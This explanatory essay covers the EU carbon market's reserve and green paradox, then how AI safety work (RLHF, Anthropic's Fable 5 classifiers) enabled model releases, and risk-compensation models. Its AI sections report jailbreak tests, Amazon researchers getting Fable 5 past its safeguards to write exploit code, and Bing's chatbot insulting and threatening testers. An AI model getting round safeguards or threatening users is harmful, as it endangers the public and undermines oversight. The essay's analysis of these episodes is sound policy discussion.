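2. If the bank exceeds 833 million, the EU auctions fewer allowances over the 12 months from September and puts the rest in the reserve. It withdraws 24 percent of the bank or, if the bank is below about 1,096 million, only the part above 833 million.
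3. The EU permanently cancels any allowances in the reserve above a set level, which is 400 million under the rule in force since 2024.
4. If the bank falls below 400 million, the EU takes 100 million allowances out of the reserve and auctions them.

For the 12 months from September 2026, the second step gives 1,023 million minus 833 million, or about 190 million allowances, which matches the figure in EcoPolitic's *190 million ETS allowances will be transferred to the market reserve* (2026). The EU reduces only the number of allowances that firms can buy later, not the number they already hold.

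By April 2026 the EU had cancelled 3.2 billion allowances, according to the European Parliament's *Market stability reserve for the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)* (2026). That is almost twice what all covered firms emitted in 2018.

### Why a later cut can raise total emissions

Gerlagh and colleagues explain the problem with a model of two periods. If s₁ and s₂ are the allowances the government plans to issue in each period, b is the number firms bank in the first, and δ is the share of that bank by which the government reduces the later supply, then total emissions are

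E = s₁ + s₂ − δb

Anything that leads firms to bank less therefore raises total emissions.

In an invented example, the government plans to issue 1,000 allowances now and 500 later, and it cancels one later allowance for every two that firms bank. Firms emit 800 tonnes now and bank 200 allowances, so the government cancels 100 of the later ones. Firms then have 400 new allowances and the 200 they banked, so they emit 600 tonnes later.

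Now suppose the government closes some coal plants, which reduces demand for allowances by 30. It can close them immediately or announce today that it will close them in the later period. When the allowance price falls, other firms increase their emissions by the same amount in each period.

| | No closures | Closures now | Closures announced for later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions now | 800 | 780 | 820 |
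| Allowances banked | 200 | 220 | 180 |
| Allowances cancelled | 100 | 110 | 90 |
| Emissions later | 600 | 610 | 590 |
| Total emissions | 1,400 | 1,390 | 1,410 |

If the plants close now, firms bank 20 more allowances. The government cancels another 10, so total emissions fall by 10 tonnes. This is less than the 30 tonnes the coal plants would have emitted, because cheaper allowances lead other firms to emit more in both periods.

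The announcement has the opposite effect. Firms expect to need fewer allowances later, so a banked allowance is worth less. Because anyone can hold allowances as an investment, the Hotelling rule applies to them too, and today's price also falls. Firms emit 20 tonnes more now and bank 20 fewer allowances, so the government cancels 10 fewer. The closures later remove 30 tonnes, but other firms emit 20 tonnes more in each period, so total emissions rise by 10 tonnes.

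In Sinn's green paradox only the timing of emissions changes, but here the total goes up as well.

For each tonne of demand that a policy removes, total emissions change by

−δη ÷ (η + 1 − δ) if it acts now

+δ ÷ (η + 1 − δ) if firms expect it to act later

Here η measures how hard it is to reduce emissions now relative to later. It is the percentage rise in the allowance price needed to remove one more tonne now, divided by the percentage rise needed to remove one more tonne later. In the example, δ is 0.5 and η is 1, so a one-tonne cut now lowers total emissions by a third of a tonne, and a one-tonne cut later raises them by the same amount. With no cancellation, δ is zero and neither cut changes total emissions, which is the ordinary waterbed effect. If δ is 1, an immediate cut lowers total emissions by its full amount, but the paradox is also at its largest. With η below 1 as well, a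 later cut of 100 tonnes raises total emissions by more than 100 tonnes.

### The size of the effect in the European market

Gerlagh and colleagues then simulated the EU system year by year from 2019 to 2066 under the 2018 rules. They chose a demand curve that gave a 2019 allowance price of €21 with those rules and €7.50 without them, close to the actual prices after and before the reform. In this simulation, the EU keeps moving allowances into the reserve until 2048.

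When the government announces in 2020 that it will cut emissions by 1 million tonnes, total emissions fall by 0.97 million tonnes if it makes the cut that year, but rise by 0.86 million tonnes if it makes the cut in 2048 or later.

The immediate cut works so well because the additional allowances stay in the bank for many years, and the EU auctions slightly fewer allowances each year as a result. If firms bank 100 more allowances and the EU withdraws 12 percent of the bank each year, the rate planned in 2018 for 2024 onward, it auctions 12 fewer in the first year and about 72 fewer over ten years, ignoring any change in price. Grischa Perino, assuming that withdrawals would end much sooner, had earlier estimated that a one-tonne cut in 2018 would lower total emissions by only 0.4 to 0.8 tonnes.

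The distant cut sets off the same process in reverse, and the effect also reinforces itself. When the EU cancels fewer allowances, firms expect a larger supply in later years, which lowers the price again and gives them even less reason to bank allowances.

This happens only if firms know about the cut well in advance. In the simulation, a cut that takes them by surprise lowers total emissions if it comes before 2048 and has no effect after that. If the announcement of a distant cut comes in 2025 or 2030 instead of 2020, emissions still rise, but by less, because firms have already made some of their banking decisions. A cut a few years before 2048 can also raise emissions if the government announces it early enough.

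A subsidised wind farm makes both kinds of cut, because it replaces coal power as soon as it opens and firms expect it to run for decades. If it opened in 2020, most of those years come well before 2048, so in this simulation it would probably have lowered total emissions. Support for a technology that won't be ready until the 2050s would have raised them.

The simulation assumes that firms foresee the market's whole future, which Gerlagh and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. A power company that plans only ten years ahead won't bank fewer allowances because of a policy for 2048. Such shortsightedness would weaken the paradox, but it wouldn't stop an immediate cut from adding to the bank of allowances.

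In Gerlagh and colleagues' baseline, the EU cancels 6.9 billion allowances in total, which lowers emissions far below what the old rules would have allowed, and they don't conclude that it should stop. The paradox concerns the effect of adding other climate policies. The researchers were especially worried about the European Green Deal of December 2019, which promised large emission cuts by 2030 and 2050 and so gave firms decades of notice.

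They recommended reducing the supply of allowances at the same time, and the EU later did so. When they wrote, the cap was due to fall by 2.2 percent of the baseline each year. In 2023 the EU raised this rate to 4.3 percent from 2024 and 4.4 percent from 2028, according to ICAP's *EU Commission publishes EU ETS review proposal* (2026).

### The rules in 2026

The EU has also changed the reserve since the simulation. When the bank of unused allowances is large, the reserve still withdraws 24 percent of it, instead of the 12 percent planned from 2024. In 2023 the reserve cancelled any allowances it held above the number auctioned in the previous year. Since 2024 it has cancelled any above a fixed 400 million.

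In April 2026 the Commission proposed to stop cancelling allowances in the reserve, so that it would hold more for possible shortages after the mid-2030s. This would have removed the paradox, provided that the EU eventually returned the whole reserve to the market. It would also have restored the ordinary waterbed effect, so immediate cuts would no longer have lowered total emissions, and firms could have emitted more overall.

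The Council, which represents the member states, and the Parliament agreed on 20 October to keep cancellation but raise the level above which allowances in the reserve are cancelled to 700 million (The Brussels Times, *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool*, 2026). The Parliament approved the deal on 24 November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions (Votemap, *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve*). The old level of 400 million applies until the decision enters into force.

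The paradox can still occur under these rules, but the figure of 0.86 no longer indicates its size. In one respect, the cap now depends more on banking than it did in the simulation. With a bank of 1,023 million allowances, the EU withdraws everything above 833 million, so if firms had banked 10 million fewer, the EU would have withdrawn 10 million fewer. At a flat rate of 24 percent, it would have withdrawn only 2.4 million fewer.

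However, the withdrawals may end long before 2048. At the end of 2024 the bank held 1,148 million allowances, according to a Commission notice on EUR-Lex, about 125 million fewer than a year earlier. At that pace, it would fall below 833 million in 2027, and the EU would stop adding to the reserve. The new cancellation level also lets the reserve keep another 300 million allowances, more than a year and a half of withdrawals at the current rate. If the withdrawals stop before the reserve passes 700 million, the EU will cancel nothing more. The total would then be fixed again, and announcing a later cut would not change it.

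A further Commission proposal, from July 2026, would lower the 833 million threshold by 4 percent a year from 2029. This could prolong the withdrawals, because they would continue even when fewer allowances are banked. Two other parts would reduce withdrawals starting in 2028. One would halve the 24 percent rate, and the other would change how the Commission counts banked allowances, lowering the 2027 figure by about 173 million. The EU's leaders hope to agree on the reform by the end of March 2027. Under all these proposals, the number of banked allowances would still determine how many the EU withdraws.

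### Caps that respond to prices

*Endogenous Emission Caps Always Induce a Green Paradox*, an earlier version of the 2021 paper, proves more generally that some reduction in demand will raise total emissions in any trading system where the supply of allowances depends on quantities such as the number of banked allowances. Choosing different thresholds therefore can't solve the problem.

A government can avoid this problem by cancelling allowances whenever it announces a policy that will reduce demand. Germany planned to do this when it decided to phase out coal power. If the coal plants in the example would have used 30 allowances, the government could remove 30 from the later supply, and the closures would no longer lower the price. But someone has to make this decision for each policy, and the EU created the reserve partly to avoid repeated political fights over supply. Firms may also expect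 demand to fall for reasons that no government announces, such as a change in what consumers buy.

Gerlagh and colleagues suggest that the EU could instead cancel more allowances when their price falls. The price falls when demand for allowances drops, and also when firms expect demand to drop later, so in both cases the EU would cancel more allowances and total emissions would fall. A group of north-eastern American states already reduces the supply of allowances for power plants when the price drops below a set level.

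However, a rule that suddenly changes the supply of allowances can make total emissions hard to predict, whether the trigger is a price or a quantity. In the European simulation, starting prices of €21.0, €21.3 and €21.4 were all consistent with the same rules and demand. Total emissions were nearly 200 million tonnes lower at the highest price than at the lowest, a difference about equal to the Netherlands' carbon dioxide emissions in 2019. Gerlagh and colleagues therefore prefer a rule that changes the supply gradually. The EU's 2023 revision removed the sudden jump in withdrawals at 833 million banked allowances, but withdrawals still depend on how many allowances are banked.

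A limit prevents backfire among the emitters it covers only if it is fixed or tightens when demand falls. The EU's cap tightens when firms bank more allowances, which they usually do when demand falls today. But when firms expect demand to fall later, they bank fewer allowances, and the cap loosens.

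## Safety methods that made AI systems fit to release

An emissions cap works because firms can count the tonnes they emit. No government sets a comparable cap on the risk from AI, so safety research can affect how many systems companies release and how soon. Two episodes suggest it has. In 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT after training it with a method that safety researchers had developed. In April 2026 Anthropic held back a new model because of its hacking ability, and two months later it released a model of the same class to the public with new safeguards.

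### How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. That alone doesn't make it helpful. At this stage, it may answer a question with five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the model to give answers that people prefer.

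Developers usually begin by paying people to write good answers to sample requests, which the model learns to imitate. The model then produces several answers to the same request, and people rank them. The developers use these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

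P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

With scores of 2 and 1, the chance is about 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the rankings as well as possible.

In the last step, the language model writes new answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. It aims for the highest possible average of

r(y) − β log(π(y) ÷ π₀(y))

where y is an answer, π(y) is the probability that the model gives it, and π₀(y) is what that probability was before this step. The second term is a penalty for moving far from the earlier model. If β is 0.1, an answer that has become 100 times as likely loses 0.46 points. Without the penalty, the model can drift towards odd text that happens to score well.

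Raters can only reward what looks good to them. They may prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, so training on their ratings can make a model more pleasant to use without improving its reliability as much.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, first wrote about the idea in 2015 and joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. He wanted to test more ambitious proposals, in which AI systems help people judge work too difficult for them to check alone. These proposals all needed a practical way to train a system on human judgements. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published experiments in which a person compared pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot. After about 900 comparisons, the robot could do a backflip. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, then started a team at OpenAI that applied the method to language models.

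### From InstructGPT to ChatGPT

In early 2022 OpenAI published results for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that it had trained with RLHF. Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about 85 percent of the time. They also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks that called for using only a supplied text, InstructGPT added information that wasn't in the text 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

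The reinforcement learning step took less than 2 percent as much computing power as OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. Because the method needed so little computing power and had such a large effect, it was commercially valuable whatever its inventors intended.

ChatGPT followed on 30 November 2022. It used a newer model, GPT-3.5, trained with RLHF on conversations, and was free to use on a website. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023, faster than any earlier consumer app. Microsoft and Google soon released chatbots of their own.

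### The charge against RLHF and Christiano's defence

Some people in the AI safety community blamed RLHF for this race. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the much less popular GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI and credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact.

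Christiano defended RLHF research in 2023. He thought RLHF still mattered little to companies' profits, because training a model on good written examples works nearly as well. He had seen comparisons of two models released by OpenAI in which the later one, trained with RLHF, was only modestly better than the earlier one, trained on examples alone. He attributed ChatGPT's success to its conversational format, its free website and the public's ignorance of how good language models had already become.

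He also thought that other people would have developed RLHF once it became profitable. He believed that the OpenAI team behind ChatGPT specialised in reinforcement learning and would have used RLHF or something equally good. In general, he expected safety research to speed up AI development only slightly. He guessed that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored any side effects, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1 percent. Even 10 percent more researchers trying to make AI more capable would, he guessed, speed up progress by only about 3 percent, because researchers get in each other's way and much depends on computing power.

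Habryka and Christiano agreed more about the amount of money than about its effect. Habryka estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 percent, a figure Christiano was willing to accept. Christiano estimated that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought this money went more directly into building powerful AI than most AI investment did. If RLHF deserves half the credit, Habryka's estimate implies that it saved the industry at least four to eight weeks. Both men were guessing, and neither had a tested model of AI progress.

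Christiano also thought the work was worthwhile because researchers who have a basic method running can see how it fails, and they learn more from real failures than from arguments about future ones. He warned that keeping AI awkward to use would only hide its abilities for a while, so people would underestimate it and progress would be more abrupt once they noticed. Critics worried that RLHF covers up a model's faults instead of removing them. Christiano replied that researchers can still study models trained without it, and that companies would otherwise hide the same faults with cruder methods.

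The claim that somebody else would soon have developed RLHF anyway weakens the cases for and against it equally. If rivals would have had the method a year later, the early work brought forward both its harm and its benefit by a year. Christiano answered that an early start gave safety researchers more time for the next steps, but he conceded that most of those steps did not work well on models of GPT-3's size. He had expected them to work on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need, so the extra time helped safety research less than he had hoped.

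### ChatGPT without RLHF

A popular chatbot would almost certainly have appeared without the safety researchers' work, because GPT-3.5 and the simpler method of training on written examples already existed. Nobody knows how much later it would have come. Christiano relied on a comparison of answer quality on ordinary tasks, but a company deciding whether to release a chatbot also cares about the worst answers that hostile users can provoke, and RLHF may have helped more with those.

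When Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to testers in February 2023, the chatbot insulted and threatened some of them. Habryka took this as a sign of what happens without RLHF, relying on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. Others thought Microsoft had used poor training data. If Habryka was right, the example also counts against his argument, because the lack of RLHF did not stop Microsoft from releasing the product. Without RLHF, the public might have had worse-behaved chatbots nearly as soon.

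RLHF also did not make a release inevitable. According to Christiano, Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant long before ChatGPT and used it only for research, although its staff believed that public demonstrations would help them raise money. He therefore thought that critics should object to companies creating hype rather than to safety research that makes products more useful.

### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

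Anthropic made a similar choice in April 2026, when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, citing the model's "large increase in capabilities". It instead gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, when the company added about 150 more organisations.

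Anthropic wanted to release such models to everyone eventually. Its April plan, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, was to first build safeguards that "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs" and try them on a less dangerous model. Willison considered the delay reasonable because it gave defenders more time.

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no AI developer, itself included, had yet built strong enough safeguards. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and described its safeguards as robust enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months had passed since the company judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on the problem in the month before launch, so it may have finished the safeguards between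 the two statements, though a week gave outsiders little time to check.

### What the Fable 5 safeguards allowed

Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations. They differ in their safeguards, mainly classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of misuse. When a classifier finds a problem, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user.

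For computer security, Anthropic divides requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a water supply | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing code that exploits a flaw, finding flaws that other available models can't find | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can also find, scanning public systems | Allow many, block a large share |
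| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing malware | Allow |

"Dual-use" activities are things that both attackers and defenders do. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, because a classifier that stops only obvious attacks will miss subtler ones. It calls this a safety margin and made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

At launch, Opus 4.8 also received most questions about biology and chemistry, along with suspected attempts at distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on Fable's answers. Anthropic said it had accepted overly broad safeguards to release Fable as soon as it safely could.

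The classifiers intervened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. In the rest, users got practically all of Mythos 5's abilities at less than half the price of Mythos Preview. Those sessions also matter to anyone worried about the pace of AI development, because programmers can use them to build more AI.

One limit directly concerned AI research, but Anthropic had not told users about it. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company dropped the policy a day after the launch, when researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage".

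### Jailbreaks and misuse

A jailbreak is a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. In one internal test, an automated attacker had 400 turns to get help with a simple hacking task and could go back and try again whenever a classifier blocked it. It succeeded 5.4 percent of the time with Fable 5 and 56.6 percent with Opus 4.8, according to SC Media. Outside testers made about 100,000 attempts in a public bug bounty and found two jailbreaks for particular tasks, but no universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made some progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short test.

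Problems with the safeguards emerged within three days. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When the US government learned of this, it imposed export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

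Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) plays down the danger, reporting that several weaker models found the same flaws and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also interrupts more harmless programming. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

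Evidence about real misuse comes mostly from Anthropic's own monitoring. Anthropic (2026) described cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and other operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The people behind them used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) identified it as distillation.

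This record is encouraging but short, because the suspension limited public access to Fable 5 to about nine weeks of the period. Anthropic can report only the misuse it notices, and criminals may have chosen other models because they were cheaper or easier to jailbreak. In that case, the safeguards protected Fable 5 from misuse but did not prevent the attacks, much as a national emissions cut can move emissions abroad.

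Later versions have kept similar protections. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1's classifiers interrupted fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5's had at launch, and that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

### If Anthropic had not built the safeguards

The link between safety work and release is much clearer for Fable 5 than for ChatGPT. Anthropic announced that it would release a Mythos-class model once it had the safeguards, and then did so. Without those safeguards, it would probably not have released Fable 5 in June, unless competition had led it to lower its standard.

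Another company might soon have released a similar model to the public. Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months of June 2026, possibly without safeguards against misuse. OpenAI was already close. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which Mythos Preview completed in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Only Mythos Preview completed a second simulation, in 3 of 10 attempts.

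Models that anyone can download were further behind. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best of them matched the hacking ability of leading private models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months in 2025. Users can remove the safeguards from downloadable models, and the developer cannot recall them. At the more recent gap, Mythos Preview's abilities would have become publicly available between August and November 2026. However, AISI cautioned that its estimate does not predict how soon downloadable models will match a jump as large as Mythos Preview's.

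On these estimates, the safeguards brought public access forward by between a few months and a year. Whether this raised the total risk depends on how well the safeguards work, because a public release reaches far more people. Suppose 200 vetted organisations have access to a model and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious incident in a year, so the expected number of incidents is 0.02 a year. If the developer then opens the model to a million people, and one in a thousand tries to cause such an incident each year, the safeguards must stop all but 1 in 50,000 of those attempts to keep the expected number at 0.02. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a large fall in the success rate of jailbreaks does not by itself show that a release is safe.

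Permanent restriction was only one alternative to releasing Fable 5, since a rival might soon have released an equally capable model with no safeguards. In that case, Fable 5 added little danger of its own and gave defenders an earlier start. But it added more danger if its release made rivals hurry. Anthropic's misuse reports and AISI's tests cannot show which is true, because neither measures how one company's release changes another's plans.

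### Legal limits in December 2026

No binding limit on the total risk from AI exists, although several laws restrict particular uses or require precautions.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. The White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. A company that breaks these promises may be embarrassed, but the accord itself gives the government no power to stop a release.

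Since August 2025, the European Union's binding AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to document how their models work and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks, reduce them, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require them to restrict or withdraw a model.

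However, the Act sets no specific limit on how much risk a general-purpose model may pose. The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, lets them set most of their own criteria for acceptable risk. The duties also apply to each model separately, so each model can become safer while the total risk grows, just as China's carbon-intensity target allows total emissions to grow while emissions per unit of GDP fall.

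The Act's separate duties for high-risk systems cover uses such as hiring, lending and medical devices. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The Act also bans a few narrow uses outright, including some forms of social scoring and, since 2 December 2026, apps that make fake nude images of people.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, follow those plans and report serious safety incidents to the state. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from January 2027. Both laws let developers decide how much risk to accept. The Justice Department may challenge them in court, because Trump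 ordered it in December 2025 to contest state AI laws.

The June export controls came closest to a binding limit on a specific model, since they took Fable 5 off the market within days of its launch. But the government imposed them in response to one report, and Anthropic complained that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic built a better classifier, so safety work again made release possible.

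## Do safer AI systems lead developers to take more risk?

Whether the safety work behind ChatGPT and Claude Fable 5 lowered total risk depends on how developers respond to having safer systems. Risk compensation means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. If a new method halves the danger of every model, and developers then release models that would be twice as dangerous as the earlier ones without that method, the risk returns to its original level.

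### Evidence from driving and motor racing

The best-known research on risk compensation concerns cars. In the 1960s the US government began to require seat belts, padded instrument panels and other safety features. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman reported that these rules had not reduced total road deaths. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, he found that fewer people died inside cars but more pedestrians and motorcyclists were killed. He tentatively suggested that better-protected drivers drove more "intensely".

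Later studies of ordinary roads found a weaker response or none. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found that wearing seat belts reduced total traffic deaths, but by much less than the federal safety agency had estimated. They found no significant evidence that people who wore belts drove less carefully. Anderson, Liang and Sabia, in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, added data up to 2019 and linked the stricter type of seat belt law to 5 to 9 percent fewer deaths among people in vehicles.

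*AI at the Wheel* (Maheshri, Winston and Wu, 2026) compared very similar cars in Texas with and without driver-assistance systems, such as automatic emergency braking. The systems reduced the risk of an accident by 11 to 14 percent. This figure already includes any change in how people drove, so any risk compensation offset only part of the benefit.

Racing drivers seem to respond more strongly. Sobel and Nesbit (2007) found in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* that drivers in NASCAR, the American stock car series, took more risks as their cars became safer. Injuries still fell, according to Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007), because the better protection outweighed the additional accidents. However, Pope and Tollison (2010) found in *Rubbin' Is Racin'* that a major safety rule also increased the danger to spectators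 and pit crews.

Racing drivers gain much more from a little extra speed than commuters do, and other people bear some of the added danger. AI developers are in a similar position, so the comparison with NASCAR is more worrying than the one with commuters.

### A developer with no rivals

Risk compensation can raise the total risk even when a developer is rational, well informed and has no competitors. In an informal model discussed among people who work on AI safety, outsiders first do an amount S of safety research. The developer then chooses how capable a system to release, C, where zero is the most capable system that carries no risk. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is

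e^(−C/S)

and the developer tries to maximise

e^(−C/S) × (C + V)

V is the value the developer places on a world without the risky system, on a scale where a catastrophe is worth zero. The best choice is C = S − V, or zero if S is smaller than V.

Suppose V is 10. In this case, more safety research makes a catastrophe more likely because the developer responds by choosing a higher capability. With 10 units of research, it releases nothing risky. With 20 units, it chooses a capability of 10, and the chance of avoiding a catastrophe falls to 61 percent. With 40 units, it chooses a capability of 30, and the chance falls to 47 percent.

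This happens because the developer weighs the percentage by which a little more capability raises the value of success against the percentage by which it lowers the chance of success. Doubling S halves the percentage loss in the chance of success, so the developer adds capability until the percentage gain in value has halved too. That requires C + V to double, and since V is fixed, C must more than double. If V is zero, C only doubles, which exactly offsets the increase in S, and the chance of success stays at 37 percent however much research outsiders do.

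The result depends on the assumption that benefits keep growing with capability without limit. If the developer can't go beyond a capability of 10, doubling safety research from 20 to 40 units raises the chance of avoiding a catastrophe from 61 to 78 percent.

Aviation illustrates both stages. Early safety improvements probably led to more crashes by making flying popular, since hardly anyone would fly if aeroplanes were still as dangerous as the Wright brothers' prototypes. Airlines today would gain little from flying less carefully, so further improvements save lives.

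The model also assumes that the developer responds at once. In practice, building and releasing a more capable system takes time, and the risk is lower until then. On the other hand, the model leaves out the possibility that a developer does less safety work of its own when outsiders do more.

### Competition and the performance boundary

Competition gives developers another reason to trade safety gains for performance. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a safety-performance trade-off model by Robert Trager and four colleagues. In the model, a company that chooses a more capable system also accepts a higher chance of disaster. A safety breakthrough lets companies keep the same performance with less risk. But they can also take on more risk again to improve performance, and companies that don't may lose to competitors that do, so competition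 can cancel the whole benefit of the breakthrough.

The outcome is different if companies are already at the model's performance boundary, where more performance is too expensive. Companies that care little about safety tend to be there, because fear of a disaster isn't holding them back. They can't respond to a safety breakthrough by increasing performance further, so the breakthrough always reduces risk. Safety research may therefore help most when developers are careless. When they are fairly careful, a small improvement may only encourage them to take more risk, and only a large one is sure to help.

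Modeling Cooperation says that total risk can increase in the model, but considers this "highly unlikely to apply in practice". The increase occurs only if the breakthrough works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins the competition.

The single-developer model also assumes that safety research works at every level of capability, which helps explain why safety research backfires so easily in it. A method that makes today's systems safer but fails on much more powerful ones gives developers little reason to build the more powerful systems, but it also offers no protection if they build them anyway.

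Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude Mythos Preview suggests that at least one leading developer was not at the boundary in April 2026. Anthropic had a more capable system than it was willing to sell, so better safeguards could change what it released. Safety research can also move the boundary. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback did so by making language models more useful. The trade-off model doesn't include this effect, but Modeling Cooperation expects less risk compensation from it than when companies are far from the boundary.

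### A numerical illustration

The numbers in this illustration are invented. A developer picks a capability, c, to maximise

0.4c − 10 × risk, where risk = k × c²

The first term is the benefit from a more capable system, and 10 is what the developer would lose in a disaster. Safety research lowers k, the danger at a given capability. The developer's best choice is c = 0.02 ÷ k.

| | Capability | Risk of disaster |
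|---|---|---|
| Before the research (k = 0.05) | 0.4 | 0.8% |
| After it (k = 0.025), developer free to choose | 0.8 | 1.6% |
| After it (k = 0.025), capability capped at 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4% |

Halving the danger at a given level of capability leads the developer to double the capability. Because risk rises with the square of capability, the total risk doubles. The research would have removed 0.4 percentage points of risk if capability had stayed the same, but it adds 0.8 instead, a rebound of 300 percent. With the cap on capability, the research removes the full 0.4 points. The cap could be a technical limit or a binding legal one.

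More realistically, each additional unit of capability is worth less than the one before. Suppose the benefit is

0.4 × (c − ½c²)

so that the developer would stop at a capability of 1 even if there were no danger. The table shows what happens as safety research halves k again and again. The last column gives the risk if the developer had kept the capability in the row above.

| k | Capability | Risk of disaster | Risk without a response |
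|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.32% | |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.44% | 0.16% |
| 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.50% | 0.22% |
| 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.44% | 0.25% |
| 0.005 | 0.80 | 0.32% | 0.22% |

Halving k from 0.02 to 0.01 lowers the risk from 0.5 to about 0.44 percent rather than to 0.25, a rebound of 78 percent. But the earlier improvements, from 0.08 to 0.02, raised the risk. The risk starts to fall only once the developer uses half the capability it would choose if there were no danger. The same kind of research can therefore backfire at first and help later, and someone who knows only that it made systems safer can't tell which stage developers have reached.

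### Races between developers

In the illustration, only the danger of a disaster restrains the developer. Rivals can also restrain each other, and safety research may weaken or strengthen that restraint.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms that earn more as their own technology improves and less as their rival's does. A disaster would end both firms' profits. If the risk of disaster is low compared with the profit from going further, each firm keeps developing its technology regardless of what the other does. If the risk is high, each prefers to stop if the other does too. Research that lowers the risk could therefore lead firms to continue a race they would otherwise have agreed to end.

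The heads of two leading developers have described their own position as high-risk. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis took a question about whether he would support pausing development if all his rivals were certain to do the same. He answered, "I think so," and Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed. Such statements are easy to make, however, and Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

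A second model by the same economists shows how safety research can also make restraint easier. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), safety knowledge advances at a steady speed, and a disaster can happen only when capabilities run ahead of it. Firms can race at full speed or pace themselves, which means advancing only as fast as safety does. If the risk is the same however far ahead capabilities are, pacing pays both firms better than racing when

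λ ≥ (1 − g) × m

where λ is the yearly risk of disaster, g is the speed of safety progress as a share of full racing speed, and m is how fast profits grow when both firms race.

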